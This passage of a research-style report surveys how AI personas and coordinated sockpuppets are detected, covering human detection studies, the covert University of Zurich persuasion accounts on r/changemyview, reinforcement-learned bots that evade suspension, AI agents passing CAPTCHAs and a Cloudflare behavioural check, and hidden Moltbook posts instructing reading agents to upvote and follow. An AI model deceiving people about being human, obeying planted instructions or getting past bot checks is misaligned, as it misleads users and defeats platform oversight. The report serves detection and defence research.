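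Li measured how similar in meaning each account's comments were to one another. The average was 0.157 for the four accounts and 0.258 for others, so the four wrote more varied comments on average. Li notes that this is evidence against a single operator and suggests either several operators or deliberately varied prompts, but elsewhere the paper treats one controller as established.

Another of Li's figures fits a single controller better. Comments from different accounts among the four had an average similarity of 0.160, almost the same as comments from the same account. If each account had its own character or independent operator, its comments should usually be more like each other than like the other accounts' comments. Here the account seems to have made no difference, as would happen if one program wrote all the comments and distributed them among the four accounts. Confirming this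 would require the similarity between unrelated accounts, which Li doesn't report.

Timing was more useful than style for linking these accounts, though random delays would have hidden the 12-second gaps. After 5 February the four accounts nearly stopped commenting, and their share of the comments Li collected fell to 0.5%.

### Personas with the same known controller

On some services, one company openly runs many of the accounts. Meta ran both "Liv" and "Brian", and Chirper.ai's software runs tens of thousands of agents, which would share addresses, schedules and often a model. Any of the methods above would connect these agents, but the connection would not be evidence of wrongdoing.

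On such a service, it is more useful to ask who wrote the characters' descriptions than who runs the accounts, because the company's software runs them all. If one customer creates fifty characters that all recommend the same shop, that customer arranged the recommendations. The company can look up who created each character without analysing style or timing. Outsiders usually can't look this up, and they have little chance of inferring it on a service where characters already resemble one another.

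Running many personas from one source does not by itself mislead people. Readers of a novel know that its characters share an author, and a company could likewise present its personas as a cast. Kumar and colleagues found 403 groups of sockpuppets with display names so similar that other users could probably tell they belonged together, and 947 groups, which they call "pretenders", with clearly different names. Pretenders tended to post in the same discussions, and moderators deleted more of their posts.

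Pretending to be different people matters most when the accounts agree with one another. In 30% of pairs, one sockpuppet supported the other, and 74% of these supporters were pretenders. In 10% of pairs, one attacked the other, sometimes with arguments so easy to refute that they may have been meant to discredit the side they appeared to defend. Disagreement between two personas is therefore weak evidence that they have different controllers, because one controller can write both sides of an argument. Kumar and colleagues did not measure whether sockpuppets changed anyone's mind, but other users downvoted the sockpuppets' posts more than ordinary posts, so they did not persuade everyone.

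Labelling each persona as AI doesn't show readers which personas share a controller. Suppose forty labelled personas on a mixed platform praise a restaurant. A reader may know that none of them has eaten there and still assume that forty different people set them up, and that the praise reflects something those people knew. If the company created all forty for an advertiser, that assumption is false. Likes, votes and follower counts can mislead in the same way, and there readers don't see the individual accounts. Company-run personas that welcome every new user with likes and replies could make a quiet service look popular.

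Showing a count of controllers for each thread or vote would correct the assumption. A site-wide count would be less useful, since readers can learn little about the forty comments in one thread from a ratio of 88 agents to one owner across the whole site. A label such as "40 accounts, 2 controllers" would show them that two parties could have arranged the agreement. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study, uses the term "thin identity" for tying an AI's actions to the humans behind it, and compares this to the rules that require banks to know their customers. A count gives readers part of that information without naming anyone.

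It would not show how much independent judgement the forty comments contain, because agents with different controllers may run on the same model. If the judgements of every two agents have a correlation of r, then n agents are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r at 0.5, forty agents are worth about two, even if they have forty owners. Goyal and colleagues cite research suggesting that groups of similar agents stop adding much to a shared task quite early for this reason. A platform that wanted readers to judge how much a consensus is worth would have to show the number of different models as well as the number of controllers.

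A public count would also be only as accurate as the records behind it. One person with ten X accounts would count as ten controllers unless the platform used some form of one-person-one-account credential. A count could also reveal too much in small threads. If a thread has only two accounts and the platform reports one controller, everyone learns that they have the same owner, even if the owner had a harmless reason to keep them apart. The platform could avoid this by showing counts only for larger threads.

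## How well people recognise AI personas

The methods described so far need software, large datasets or a company's private records. Ordinary users can only see what an account posts and, on some services, talk to it. Platforms still rely on users, whose reports often alert moderators to suspicious accounts.

### One-to-one conversations

The best-known experiments use the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, one person exchanged text messages with a human and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was the human. Random guessing would be right half the time. Some LLMs received only a brief instruction to pass as human. Others also received a character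 to play, a young introvert who uses slang and knows internet culture. The study included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that participants were paying attention.

| Machine | Undergraduates picked it as the human | Prolific workers picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a character | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a character | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without a character | 28% | 42% |
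| Llama 3.1 405B without a character | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without a character | 17% | 25% |

The first two rows matter most here, since an AI persona has a character by definition. A result of 76% means that interrogators saw a difference between their partners but drew the wrong conclusion from it, because GPT-4.5 matched their idea of a person better than the person did. Each time, they also took a real person for the machine. Across both groups, this happened in 185 of the 254 games against GPT-4.5 with a character.

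Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran a second study in which 205 people played 396 fifteen-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, and its successor, GPT-5, also reached at least 50%. In the shorter games, the undergraduates did somewhat better than the Prolific workers. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests this was because the undergraduates could question one another about campus life, which strangers on Prolific could not do.

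### Threads and groups

*The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) showed 203 people pairs of discussions about the same Reddit post. One was real, and an LLM had written the other with the same length and structure. People identified the real one 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They were right 66% of the time when GPT-4o had written the fake and 56% when Llama 3 70B had. Accuracy was highest for threads of eight comments and fell back towards chance at sixteen, perhaps because readers lost focus. The models were told only to behave like Reddit users and had no characters to play, so a controller who took more trouble could probably fool more people.

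In *LLMs Among Us* (2024), Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner had people and LLM personas discuss politics together on a private server running Mastodon, software similar to Twitter. Participants knew that both kinds of account were present but classified only 42% of them correctly, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The choice of persona mattered more than the choice of model. For *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues asked more than 1,000 people to judge whether posts from discussion threads were written by humans or LLMs, and they also did poorly. *Sleeper Social Bots* (2024) describes a similar demonstration in which students on a private Mastodon server failed to identify the bots. All three used models that are now obsolete.

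In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 LLM agents into chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time. Afterwards, everyone named the members they thought were human. The paper reports an accuracy of 72% for the people and compares it with 12.5%, the chance of guessing the exact set of humans in a room. It also reports that people found 66% of the humans, and that half of the members they named as human were human. The 72% is consistent with these two figures if it counts verdicts on individual members, about 28% of whom were human. In that case, calling every member an AI would also have scored 72%.

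People in those rooms had some skill. Half of the members they picked as human were human, compared with 28% if they had picked at random. But the other half were LLMs, and fairly small ones by current standards. The task resembles that of a visitor trying to find the people on a service where most accounts are AI. The LLMs also judged one another but did worse, with 47% accuracy, and called too many members human.

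### Imitations of someone the judge knows

The undergraduates' advantage suggests that shared background helps, and several recent experiments have tested this directly by having an LLM imitate one real person. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built imitations from ten years of a volunteer's private messages. For each question, judges ranked six replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. One was the volunteer's own and five came from versions of the model. The seven judges who had been the volunteer's friends for at least three years put the real reply first more often than any imitation. The five strangers, who had read only a short profile of the volunteer, preferred one of the imitations to the real replies.

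The model in that study was small, with only 7 billion parameters, and better imitations narrow the friends' advantage. In *IMPersona* (2025), a system trained on a person's messages and given a memory passed as that person in 44% of conversations with people who knew them, compared with 25% for the best system that relied on instructions alone. It fooled some close family members.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, returned to Turing's design of one judge and two partners. They gave an LLM system ten years of one author's messages, then had 20 of the author's friends and colleagues chat with the author and the system together for up to ten minutes. The judges picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds (65%), but with so few rounds the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. In ten other rounds, the system competed against a friend who was also imitating the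 author, and judges chose the system seven times.

The rules kept the conversation on a set topic and barred the kind of question a real friend would ask, such as what the judge had given the author for a birthday. Knowing someone is therefore probably a better defence than these results suggest, at least against an impostor who has not read the old messages.

That defence is mostly missing on AI-persona platforms because the characters are invented. Someone who has followed a persona for a year still knows it only from its own posts, and nobody knows the character offline who could point out that a post sounds unlike it. None of these experiments covers long acquaintance of this kind.

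### The covert accounts on r/changemyview

Participants in all of these experiments knew they were looking for AI. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran LLM-written accounts on r/changemyview without telling its members. On this Reddit board, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For part of the experiment, an LLM guessed the poster's age, gender and politics from their posting history so that the reply could be tailored to them.

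The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment, and the moderators told the members in April 2025. The moderators objected that nobody had consented, that the board bans undisclosed AI comments, and that the accounts had invented traumas to influence people who came in good faith. The researchers answered that asking for consent would have made the experiment impossible, that they had checked each comment before posting it, and that society needed to know how persuasive such accounts are. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and threatened legal action. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

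A draft that had already circulated reported that the accounts won deltas several times as often as human commenters, and that members never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. This is some evidence that LLM accounts can take part in a busy community for months without an outcry. It doesn't measure how well people detect them, because nobody asked the members which accounts they thought were AI. The board's rules also barred members from accusing one another of bad faith, so a suspicious reader had reason to stay silent or write to the moderators privately. The researchers had vetted every comment, which a controller running thousands of accounts would not do. According to Reddit, its systems had caught many of the accounts, using information that members never see.

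### Bots that learn to hide

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) examined how people and detectors cope with bots that adapt. The data came from a five-day experiment on DartPost, a mock social network. The experiment recruited 225 people, of whom 86 actively took part, and added 80 bots in four campaigns, each pushing one opinion, such as support for a wealth tax. The program controlling each campaign had learned by trial and error, with rewards for winning followers and shifting opinions and penalties when an automatic detector suspended a bot. It could also replace suspended bots with spare accounts.

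At the end of each day, participants listed the accounts they suspected, without learning whether they were right. Bots made up 26% of all 305 accounts, but 47% of those that people reported once, 63% of those reported twice and six of the seven reported four times. But nobody ever reported 228 of the accounts, including 38 of the 80 bots.

La Gatta and colleagues then compared the reports with automatic detectors and with combinations of the two:

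| Who decides | Precision | Share of bots caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, any report counts | 58% | 53% | 58% |
| People, reports weighted by each reporter's record | 67% | 51% | 65% |
| Most accurate detector, trained on other data | 56% | 60% | 56% |
| Most accurate single detector, retrained on this experiment | 74% | 71% | 72% |
| Best blend of retrained detectors | 83% | 68% | 78% |
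| The same blend plus people's reports | 87% | 68% | 80% |

The human figures are consistent with a test on the 80 bots and the 86 active people, where calling every account human would have scored 52%. On bots that were new to them, the detectors performed close to chance, and one flagged every account. The weighted human reports did better, but La Gatta and colleagues set the weights by checking each reporter's judgements on the same accounts they used for the test. A platform would have to rely on reporters' records from earlier cases, which might not predict as well.

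The last three rows apply only if somebody already has correct labels for most of the accounts in the campaign and can retrain on them. Adding people's judgements to the blend then raises accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, or about three accounts. The paper's best headline result for a combination, an F1 of 0.80, can't be right as printed, because F1 never exceeds the average of precision and catch rate, which are reported as 74% and 75%. Combining people and detectors still makes sense because they mostly flagged different accounts, but this experiment supports only a small gain.

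People's reports may be more useful as training data. La Gatta and colleagues retrained the detectors each day on accounts that participants had reported. The improvement was often as large as with labels known to be correct, although on some days the reports made a detector worse. The comparison favours the reports, because the known labels covered only accounts that the detector had already classified correctly, and retraining on those improves it little.

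### Cues and practice

In Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators mostly made small talk (61% of games) or asked about opinions, feelings and humour (50%). Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least successful, probably because LLMs are trained on so much text about both. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried commands such as telling their partner to ignore its instructions, though they may simply have been better players. When people explained their verdicts, they most often cited writing style or the flow of the conversation. Explanations that accompanied correct verdicts were about how a partner handled questions and whether it lacked knowledge that any AI would have.

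Readers of the Reddit threads also relied on style. Bouleimen and colleagues asked participants how they had recognised the fakes and analysed the answers of the 58 who had judged at least 80% of their pairs correctly. These 58 most often mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm, then formality and excessive agreement. They may not have been especially perceptive. Each had judged about six pairs, and if all 203 participants had had the same 61% chance of being right each time, about 50 would have reached that score by luck.

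People and LLMs write in measurably different styles. In the Turing Hotel, people wrote about five words per message, the LLMs wrote more than three times as many, and people made about twice as many spelling mistakes. A controller can ask an LLM for short messages with typos, but a trained program can still use subtler differences. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), a classifier recognised LLM replies with at least 85% accuracy.

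It is unclear what makes someone good at recognising AI personas. La Gatta and colleagues found that participants aged 35 or over did better than younger ones, and that those with at most a bachelor's degree did far better than those with a master's. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a study of Twitter profiles, found that older people did worse and education made no difference. Neither age nor knowledge of LLMs had a consistent effect in Jones and Bergen's games. By contrast, *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) reports that in the IMPersona experiment the best predictors of spotting the imitation were how often the judge and the person being imitated texted each other and how much the judge had used AI before.

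Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that 1,054 people couldn't reliably tell LLM-written from human-written news, although self-described experts in the subject did better. Accuracy fell after about 30 judgements in a row. That finding must rest on a minority of participants, since the average person made only two judgements, but it fits the common experience of scrolling through a long feed.

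Practice seems to help when people find out whether they were right. La Gatta's participants didn't find out, and they got no better over five days. Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting AI Impostors*, had children at a summer camp play a game that revealed at the end which players were AI. The children, usually in groups of three, chatted under code names with an equal number of LLM doubles, each imitating one of them, and voted every 100 seconds on whom to throw out. With three children and three doubles, a child voting at random in the first round would pick an AI 60% of the time. The children's votes were right 79.3% of the time on the first day and 86.7% on the second, even though the doubles had more personal information to use by then.

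The improvement is not conclusive (p = 0.10 in the simplest test), and no group played without seeing the answers. The students' tactics changed more clearly. Questions that exploited what the AI couldn't know rose from 3% of messages to 15%. One student asked what colour the wall was, and another asked how many people were in the chat. The AI answered six, though only three of the six participants were human. Attempts to coordinate votes doubled.

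These are good tactics for children sitting in the same room, but people on a social network don't share a room, and a persona can invent details of its surroundings. The students' task was also easier because each could recognise the double that claimed to be them. The model was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the students would do against a current one.

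### Seeing bots where there are none

People also overestimate how common bots are. Yan and colleagues at Indiana University asked 964 Americans recruited online what share of social media accounts were bots, and the average answer was 31.9%. Twitter's figure was 5%, and an academic estimate for 2017 was 9% to 15%. These estimates are uncertain and don't all measure the same thing, but even Elon Musk, who was disputing Twitter's figure at the time, said 20%.

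Participants then labelled 20 Twitter profiles, half of them bot-like, as bot or human without learning the answers. Their estimate of the share of bots on Twitter rose to 37.8%, although the task gave them no information about Twitter as a whole. Their confidence in their judgement fell from 4.8 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. Confidence before the task explained less than 1% of the differences in accuracy, and confidence afterwards explained no measurable share. Those who became more confident did slightly worse. The study had no control group, so some of these changes may come from asking the same questions twice. The team had also chosen the profiles partly with Botometer.

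People more readily accept a political account as human when it is on their own side. Yan's earlier study, *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots* (2021), tested 656 people on political profiles. Democrats were more likely to mistake real conservatives for bots, and Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for real people.

The belief that political opponents are bots can spread on its own. In October 2026, many people repeated an unconfirmed story that Ukrainian strikes on Russian data centres had silenced Russia's bots. *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none", 2026), published by the Ukrainian site Texty.org.ua, quotes Renée DiResta, a former research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, who says the story appeals to people because it supports the comforting idea that their political opponents aren't real.

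### What this means where AI accounts belong

Users can't be the safeguard on a mixed platform. La Gatta's weighted reports caught 51% of the bots and wrongly flagged 20 of the 86 people. At those rates, users of the earlier example service, where 2,000 of the 40,000 accounts that claim to be people are covertly AI, would catch about 1,030 of the covert accounts and accuse about 8,840 people. Roughly nine in ten accusations would be false. The rates would differ on a real service, where most readers aren't searching for bots and would report far fewer accounts of either kind, but those readers would also miss more of the covert accounts.

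People mistaken for bots can't easily prove otherwise, because an LLM can also claim to be human. Careful writers using a second language are probably mistaken for bots more often, since their writing tends to have the cues that readers mention, such as formal wording, politeness and a lack of slang. Automatic text detectors similarly misclassified TOEFL essays as AI-written. Telling users to be more vigilant could therefore do harm unless it also makes them more accurate. In Yan's experiment, a round of bot-spotting without feedback mainly made people more suspicious and less sure of themselves.

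Perhaps none of this matters to users who came for AI. People who open Chirper.ai or Butterflies hardly need to identify the AI accounts, and Character.AI's users chose to talk to characters they knew were artificial. All 29 children who tried the impostor game at a pilot event called it a fun way to learn about AI.

The other evidence is less encouraging, though little of it concerns sanctioned personas. When Yan and colleagues asked people to rank responses to social bots, 14.5% gave the top rank to accepting bot manipulation as the "new normal", which sounds more like resignation than approval. The share who wanted the strictest rules rose from 27.1% to 38.6% after the exercise. Most users ignored Meta's own AI profiles, and many who noticed them objected. The accounts on r/changemyview had lied about who they were, so the anger there can't show how people would react to an openly AI persona.

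Users may also know that a service includes AI accounts without knowing which ones they are. Jones and Bergen's interrogators knew that one of their two partners was a machine, but this didn't help them identify it. Knowing that AI was involved didn't make the children entirely comfortable either. Several were frightened when their doubles used slang they had never supplied or guessed their interests. A person may happily share a feed with AI personas and still feel cheated on discovering that the stranger who sympathised about a divorce was one of them. None of these experiments tested whether users of mixed services feel that way, but a company could ask its users.

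## Entry tests and credentials

A platform can check whether visitors are people or AIs before letting them post, so its users don't have to guess. It can set a test that only the right kind of visitor should pass, or ask for a credential showing that someone it trusts has already checked them.

### Tests that only people should pass

A CAPTCHA is a test set and marked by a computer, designed to be easy for people to pass and hard for programs. A history from Rutgers University begins in 1997, when spammers were using programs to submit web addresses to the search engine AltaVista. AltaVista's Andrei Broder and his team made users retype distorted text from an image, which people could read and text-recognition software could not. In 2000, Luis von Ahn and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University coined the name, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans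 Apart". Their version showed one of 850 English words, and Yahoo used it to keep programs from opening accounts.

An entry test measures an ability, such as reading warped letters. Passing suggests that a visitor is human only while programs lack that ability, and programs have tended to acquire it. By 2014, Google's software could read the distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. Designers switched to asking visitors to pick out buses or bridges in photographs. In 2024, a team at ETH Zürich solved Google's photograph test every time with publicly available software. By then, Google had also begun to judge how visitors behaved, including how smoothly they moved the mouse. In 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent passed a behavioral check run by the internet security company Cloudflare by moving the cursor, clicking and waiting much as a person would.

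Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, measured how well general-purpose AI agents handle these tests. They built ten kinds of CAPTCHA, including sliders to drag into place, icons to click in order and scrambled pictures to restore. Eight models worked through them by looking at the page, clicking and dragging. Song and colleagues then added distracting content to the pages, made some of the puzzles harder, and in a separate test also required a plausible record of clicks and drags behind each correct answer. The four strongest models passed at these rates:

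| Model | Clean page | Distracting page | Harder puzzles | Record of actions also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 62% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 70% | 37% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 58% | 49% | 9% | 11% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because only five kinds of puzzle had harder versions and eight had checks on the actions. On those eight, Opus 4.6 scored 88% without the checks and 24% with them. It usually got the right answer, but often in a way that the checker rejected.

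Song and colleagues conclude that agents can't yet reliably stand in for people on protected sites, but their results are less reassuring for a site that wants to keep programs out. If Gemini 3.1 Pro passes 45% of the time and the site allows three independent attempts, it gets in 83% of the time (1 − 0.55³). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since the study, so current agents probably do better. The main results compare the models only with one another, so they don't show how many real visitors the check on actions would turn away.

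Each round of harder puzzles also makes people fail more often, especially those with poor eyesight. One recent design uses optical illusions. In a test, LLMs failed it every time and people passed 83% of the time, so it turned away about one person in six. Newer models may be able to pass it.

### Tests that only AI should pass

Moltbook needs the opposite test, one that admits agents and keeps people from posting. It had no such test when it opened and added one in early February 2026. An account that submits content receives a lobster-themed maths problem in garbled text and has a short time to answer. An LLM can read the text much faster than a person.

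Browser Use, whose software lets AI agents operate web browsers, tried something similar for sign-ups. As Secilmis explains in *Prove You Are a Robot*, a program picked a type of maths problem, the quantities and a language at random, wrote every number as words in that language, and then scrambled the capitals, spaces and punctuation. In the published example, two trains start 100 miles apart and approach each other at a combined 118 miles per hour, while a bird flies back and forth between them at 116 miles per hour. The numbers are in Toki Pona, an invented language with a tiny vocabulary. The trains meet after 100/118 hours, by which time the bird has flown about 98.3 miles.

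Browser Use did not need to keep people out, because they could sign up in the ordinary way. It retired the experiment in August 2026 and now tells users to create an API key, a secret code that identifies their account to the service, and give it to their agent. In effect, it went back to checking whose account a visitor was using instead of whether the visitor was an AI.

Moltbook still uses its test. *When Agents Talk*, by the research company 10a Labs, reports that people can pass it and publish through the site's API. A post that passes may therefore come from an agent or from a program a person controls.

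The same study found two floods of posts on Moltbook from accounts called Hackerclaw and thehackerman, probably the work of one operator. One flood consisted of 5,295 copies or variants of a message offering "Karma for Karma" and promising "No more humans", and 4,999 of them appeared within one minute. The other consisted of 1,884 posts that began with a friendly greeting and contained hidden instructions meant to make agents that read them upvote and follow. Together, the floods made up about 3% of the 228,684 posts that 10a Labs collected from the site's first seventeen days.

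10a Labs presents this as evidence that a few people can get past agent verification, but both floods happened on 31 January, before the test existed. They show how fast two accounts could post on a site with almost no defences. (The last posts came at 20:53 UTC, more than three hours after Ning Li says the site shut down, so Li's January date is probably wrong.) Nobody knows whether the test would have slowed the operator down, though it would have required a correct answer for each post.

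A limit on posts per minute would have stopped both floods without testing anyone, but such a limit works only if accounts are hard to get. At the time, anyone could register as many agents as they liked, so an operator could have spread 5,000 posts over 5,000 accounts.

### What a pass shows

A test of either kind shows that whoever runs the account has access to some ability, but it can't show who decides what the account posts. This limitation mattered little when the abilities of people and programs barely overlapped, but a person with an AI tool now has both sets of abilities.

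| Who is behind the account | Test for people | Test for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person without AI tools | Usually passes | Usually fails |
| A person with AI tools | Passes | Passes |
| An AI agent acting unprompted | Often passes | Passes |
| A simple script without AI | Fails | Fails |

The tests still stop simple scripts, which produce a lot of spam. They don't separate the two middle rows, which are the ones that matter on an agent-only platform. An owner who tells an agent what to post doesn't have to think about the test, because the agent solves the puzzle as part of posting.

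Suppose 100 accounts try to post on a platform meant for AI accounts. Ninety are agents acting unprompted, nine are agents whose owners tell them what to post, and one belongs to a person typing by hand. An entry test that works perfectly stops only the person, so the share of accounts under human direction falls from 10% to 9.1%.

A CAPTCHA gets weaker as AI improves, but a test meant to admit only AI does not, because unaided people won't get faster at reading garbled text. However, most people who want to post on Moltbook have AI to help them. A short time limit can make it impractical to type an answer by hand, but it doesn't show who chose the subject of the post.

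### One credential per person

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose replacing tests of ability with a one-time check. A *personhood credential* is a digital certificate in which an issuer vouches that the holder is a real person who hasn't already received one from that issuer. The proposal relies on two things AI systems could not do in 2024, pass as a person offline and break strong cryptography. The cryptography would fail if a human or AI found a better attack, so issuers would have to be ready to replace it.

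The system would work as follows:

1. A person gives an issuer evidence with an offline component. They might appear in person, or show a passport, which they could only have obtained by doing so at some point.
2. The issuer checks that it has not given this person a credential before, and then issues one, which the person keeps on their own device.
3. When a website asks for proof, the device replies with a *zero-knowledge proof*. This is a cryptographic method of convincing the site that the device holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
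4. The site opens an account under a pseudonym that works only on that site. If the same person asks for another account, the site can tell that they have already had one but not who they are.
5. The credential expires after a while, or the issuer periodically checks that the original holder still has it.

It may seem impossible for a site to recognise a returning credential that it can't identify. One way to do it is for the device to choose a secret number s at enrolment, which the issuer signs without seeing. For each site, the device then calculates

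tag = F(s, name of the site)

where F is a function whose output gives away nothing about s. A person always has the same tag on the same site, so the site can count accounts per tag. On another site the tag is different, and nobody without s can tell that the two tags belong together, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the issuer signed the number from which the device made the tag.

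A site can allow more than one account per person, as long as it limits the number. Adler and colleagues also want several competing issuers, each giving one credential per person, so the total per person depends on how many issuers a site accepts. With five issuers and three accounts per credential, one person could have at most 15 verified accounts. That limit is loose, but far below the thousands of accounts that a short program can register on a site with no limit.

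One of their invented examples resembles an AI-persona platform. A company lets influencers create talking video avatars of themselves or of fictional characters, and some customers use these for extortion or political manipulation. When the company suspends them, they return under new names. Personhood credentials could let the company cap the number of avatars per person and keep a suspended customer from coming back, without learning anyone's legal name. Because the cap applies to the person who creates the avatars, it would work just as well for LLM-written personas that nobody mistakes for people.

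On a mixed platform, readers would learn more from seeing a badge for verified people than from seeing that an account lacks one. Take again the 40,000 accounts that claim to be human, of which 2,000 are covertly AI. Suppose that 30% of the real people get a badge and that controllers get one for 5% of the covert accounts. The badge would then appear on 11,400 people and 100 covert AI accounts, so more than 99% of the accounts with a badge would belong to real people. Among the accounts without a badge, the share that is covertly AI would rise only from 5% to 6.7%, so a reader who treated all of them as bots would be wrong about fourteen times out of fifteen.

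### Lending, theft, exclusion and power

A credential can't show who is using the account it opened, so its holder can verify an account and then let an AI agent run it. Adler and colleagues admit this but argue that the harm is smaller, because someone running a romance scam with one verified profile will reach fewer victims than someone with hundreds.

They also expect "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and hand them over to bots, if sites don't limit how often a credential can be used. An underground market for registering accounts already exists, worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million in 2022 by one estimate they cite. Limits raise the price without closing the market. If a site allows three accounts per credential, a controller who wants 500 personas has to find 167 people willing to lend theirs, and each of them risks losing access to the site. Stolen credentials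 create the same problem, which is one reason for the expiry dates and repeated checks in step 5. Frequent checks make stolen and borrowed credentials less useful, but they also inconvenience honest holders.

Some people will have no credential. An issuer that relies on passports excludes people without one, and a system that keeps the credential on a phone excludes people without a suitable phone. Several issuers with different requirements would reduce the problem, but a site that made verification compulsory would still shut out anyone whom none of them accepted. Paid subscriptions, which some sites use to make bots expensive, have a similar defect because they are hardest to afford for people with low incomes.

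Issuers would also have considerable power. A sole issuer could set any terms it liked and, by refusing someone a credential, keep them off every site that required one. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers partly for this reason, although each additional issuer gives everyone another credential to misuse. They warn that a government that issues credentials might force websites to hand over their records, so a system must withstand that too if it is to fully protect privacy. They are more worried that, without such credentials, institutions swamped by AI accounts might demand legal identification from everyone and end up with a record of what each named person does online.

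Two of the paper's three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, founded the company behind World ID, the best-known system of this kind. The paper takes no position on which design is best and says a credential need not involve biometrics.

### World ID and Reddit

World ID uses biometric data from the Orb, a device made by Altman's firm, Tools for Humanity, that scans a person's iris. According to The Block's *Reddit weighs using eyeball-scanning tech created by World crypto project*, the scan produces a unique mark for each person, and new users receive some of the project's cryptocurrency as a bonus. World launched in the United States in spring 2025 and partnered with Match Group, Tinder's owner, to try the system on Tinder in Japan.

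Iris scans work well for enforcing one credential per person, since people can't easily acquire a second set of irises. They also create risks that passports don't. According to Rutgers University's account, people can't change their irises if the data is stolen, a central database could be used for mass surveillance, and people might have to submit to scans to use ordinary services. The bonus may also attract people who have no use for the credential and would therefore have less reason to refuse an offer to borrow it.

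Reddit has so far chosen a lighter check. On 25 March 2026, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that accounts showing signs of automation would have to confirm that a human was behind them (PPC Land, 2026). One sign is how quickly an account writes. Most users will never see the request, and Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the checks rely for now on passkeys, which are login keys stored on a user's device, and on Face ID, Apple's facial recognition. Reddit was also considering World ID and government identity documents. It would rather avoid the documents but may have to use them where laws require age checks.

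According to Biometric Update, Huffman told the talk show TBPN that the aim is to find out whether a human is using Reddit at that moment, "regardless of the tooling you're using". Reddit's sitewide rules do not prohibit writing posts with AI, though moderators can ban it on their own boards. The check does not test who wrote the text, so someone who has an LLM write every comment should pass, and so should the controller of a covert AI persona who is present to touch the sensor.

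A passkey also falls short of a personhood credential, because one person can have many passkeys. Huffman concedes in his post that they offer "no proof of individuality". Adler and colleagues make the same point about phone numbers, email addresses and security hardware, none of which is scarce enough to show that two accounts belong to different people. Reddit's check might inconvenience a person with fifty sockpuppets, but it would not link the accounts to each other.

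The arrangement makes better use of an unreliable detector than banning would. On the earlier example service where 5% of accounts are AI, about half of the accounts that the detector flagged belonged to people. Deleting every flagged account would wrong these people, whereas touching a sensor takes most of them a few seconds. A controller who runs 500 flagged accounts has to respond 500 times. The company could therefore lower the detector's threshold and catch more AI accounts, as long as it had another way to check people without a suitable device.

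### Signed identities for agents

An AI persona can't hold a personhood credential, but the person who controls it can. Adler and colleagues suggest that an agent could prove it acts for a person who holds a credential. They want agents to have new infrastructure comparable to HTTPS, which lets a browser check that it has reached the site named in the address bar.

To give an agent a signed identity, an issuer could first check its controller, who may be a person or a company. The agent would receive a private cryptographic key for signing and a public key that anyone can use to check its signatures. The controller would sign a statement that the agent with this public key acts on their behalf, perhaps with an expiry date and a list of what it may do, and the agent would sign each of its posts. A platform that checks both signatures would know which controller is responsible for a post, and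 could act against all of that controller's agents at once if the controller breaks the rules.

Moltbook has a weaker version, in which agents get their API credentials through a process that links them to a human owner, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Many agents seem to operate without completing the link. In June 2026, the site listed only 206,839 of its registered agents, or about 7%, as verified by a human. Even these are tied only to X handles, which are too easy to create in bulk to support a reliable limit on agents per owner.

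Moltbook's agents also identify themselves with an API key instead of a signature. The site keeps a copy of each key, and anyone who obtains a key can post as that agent, so the exposed database put every agent on the site at risk in January. If agents signed their posts, the site would need only their public keys, which a thief could not use to sign a post.

Signing would not establish that an agent acts on its own, because the software can use a private key to sign any text, including a paragraph the owner typed. The owner is responsible for the post either way, so a platform can deal with spam, fraud or vote-rigging without knowing who wrote it. Authorship would still matter to visitors who come to Moltbook to see what agents do unprompted, and a signature would not help them determine it.

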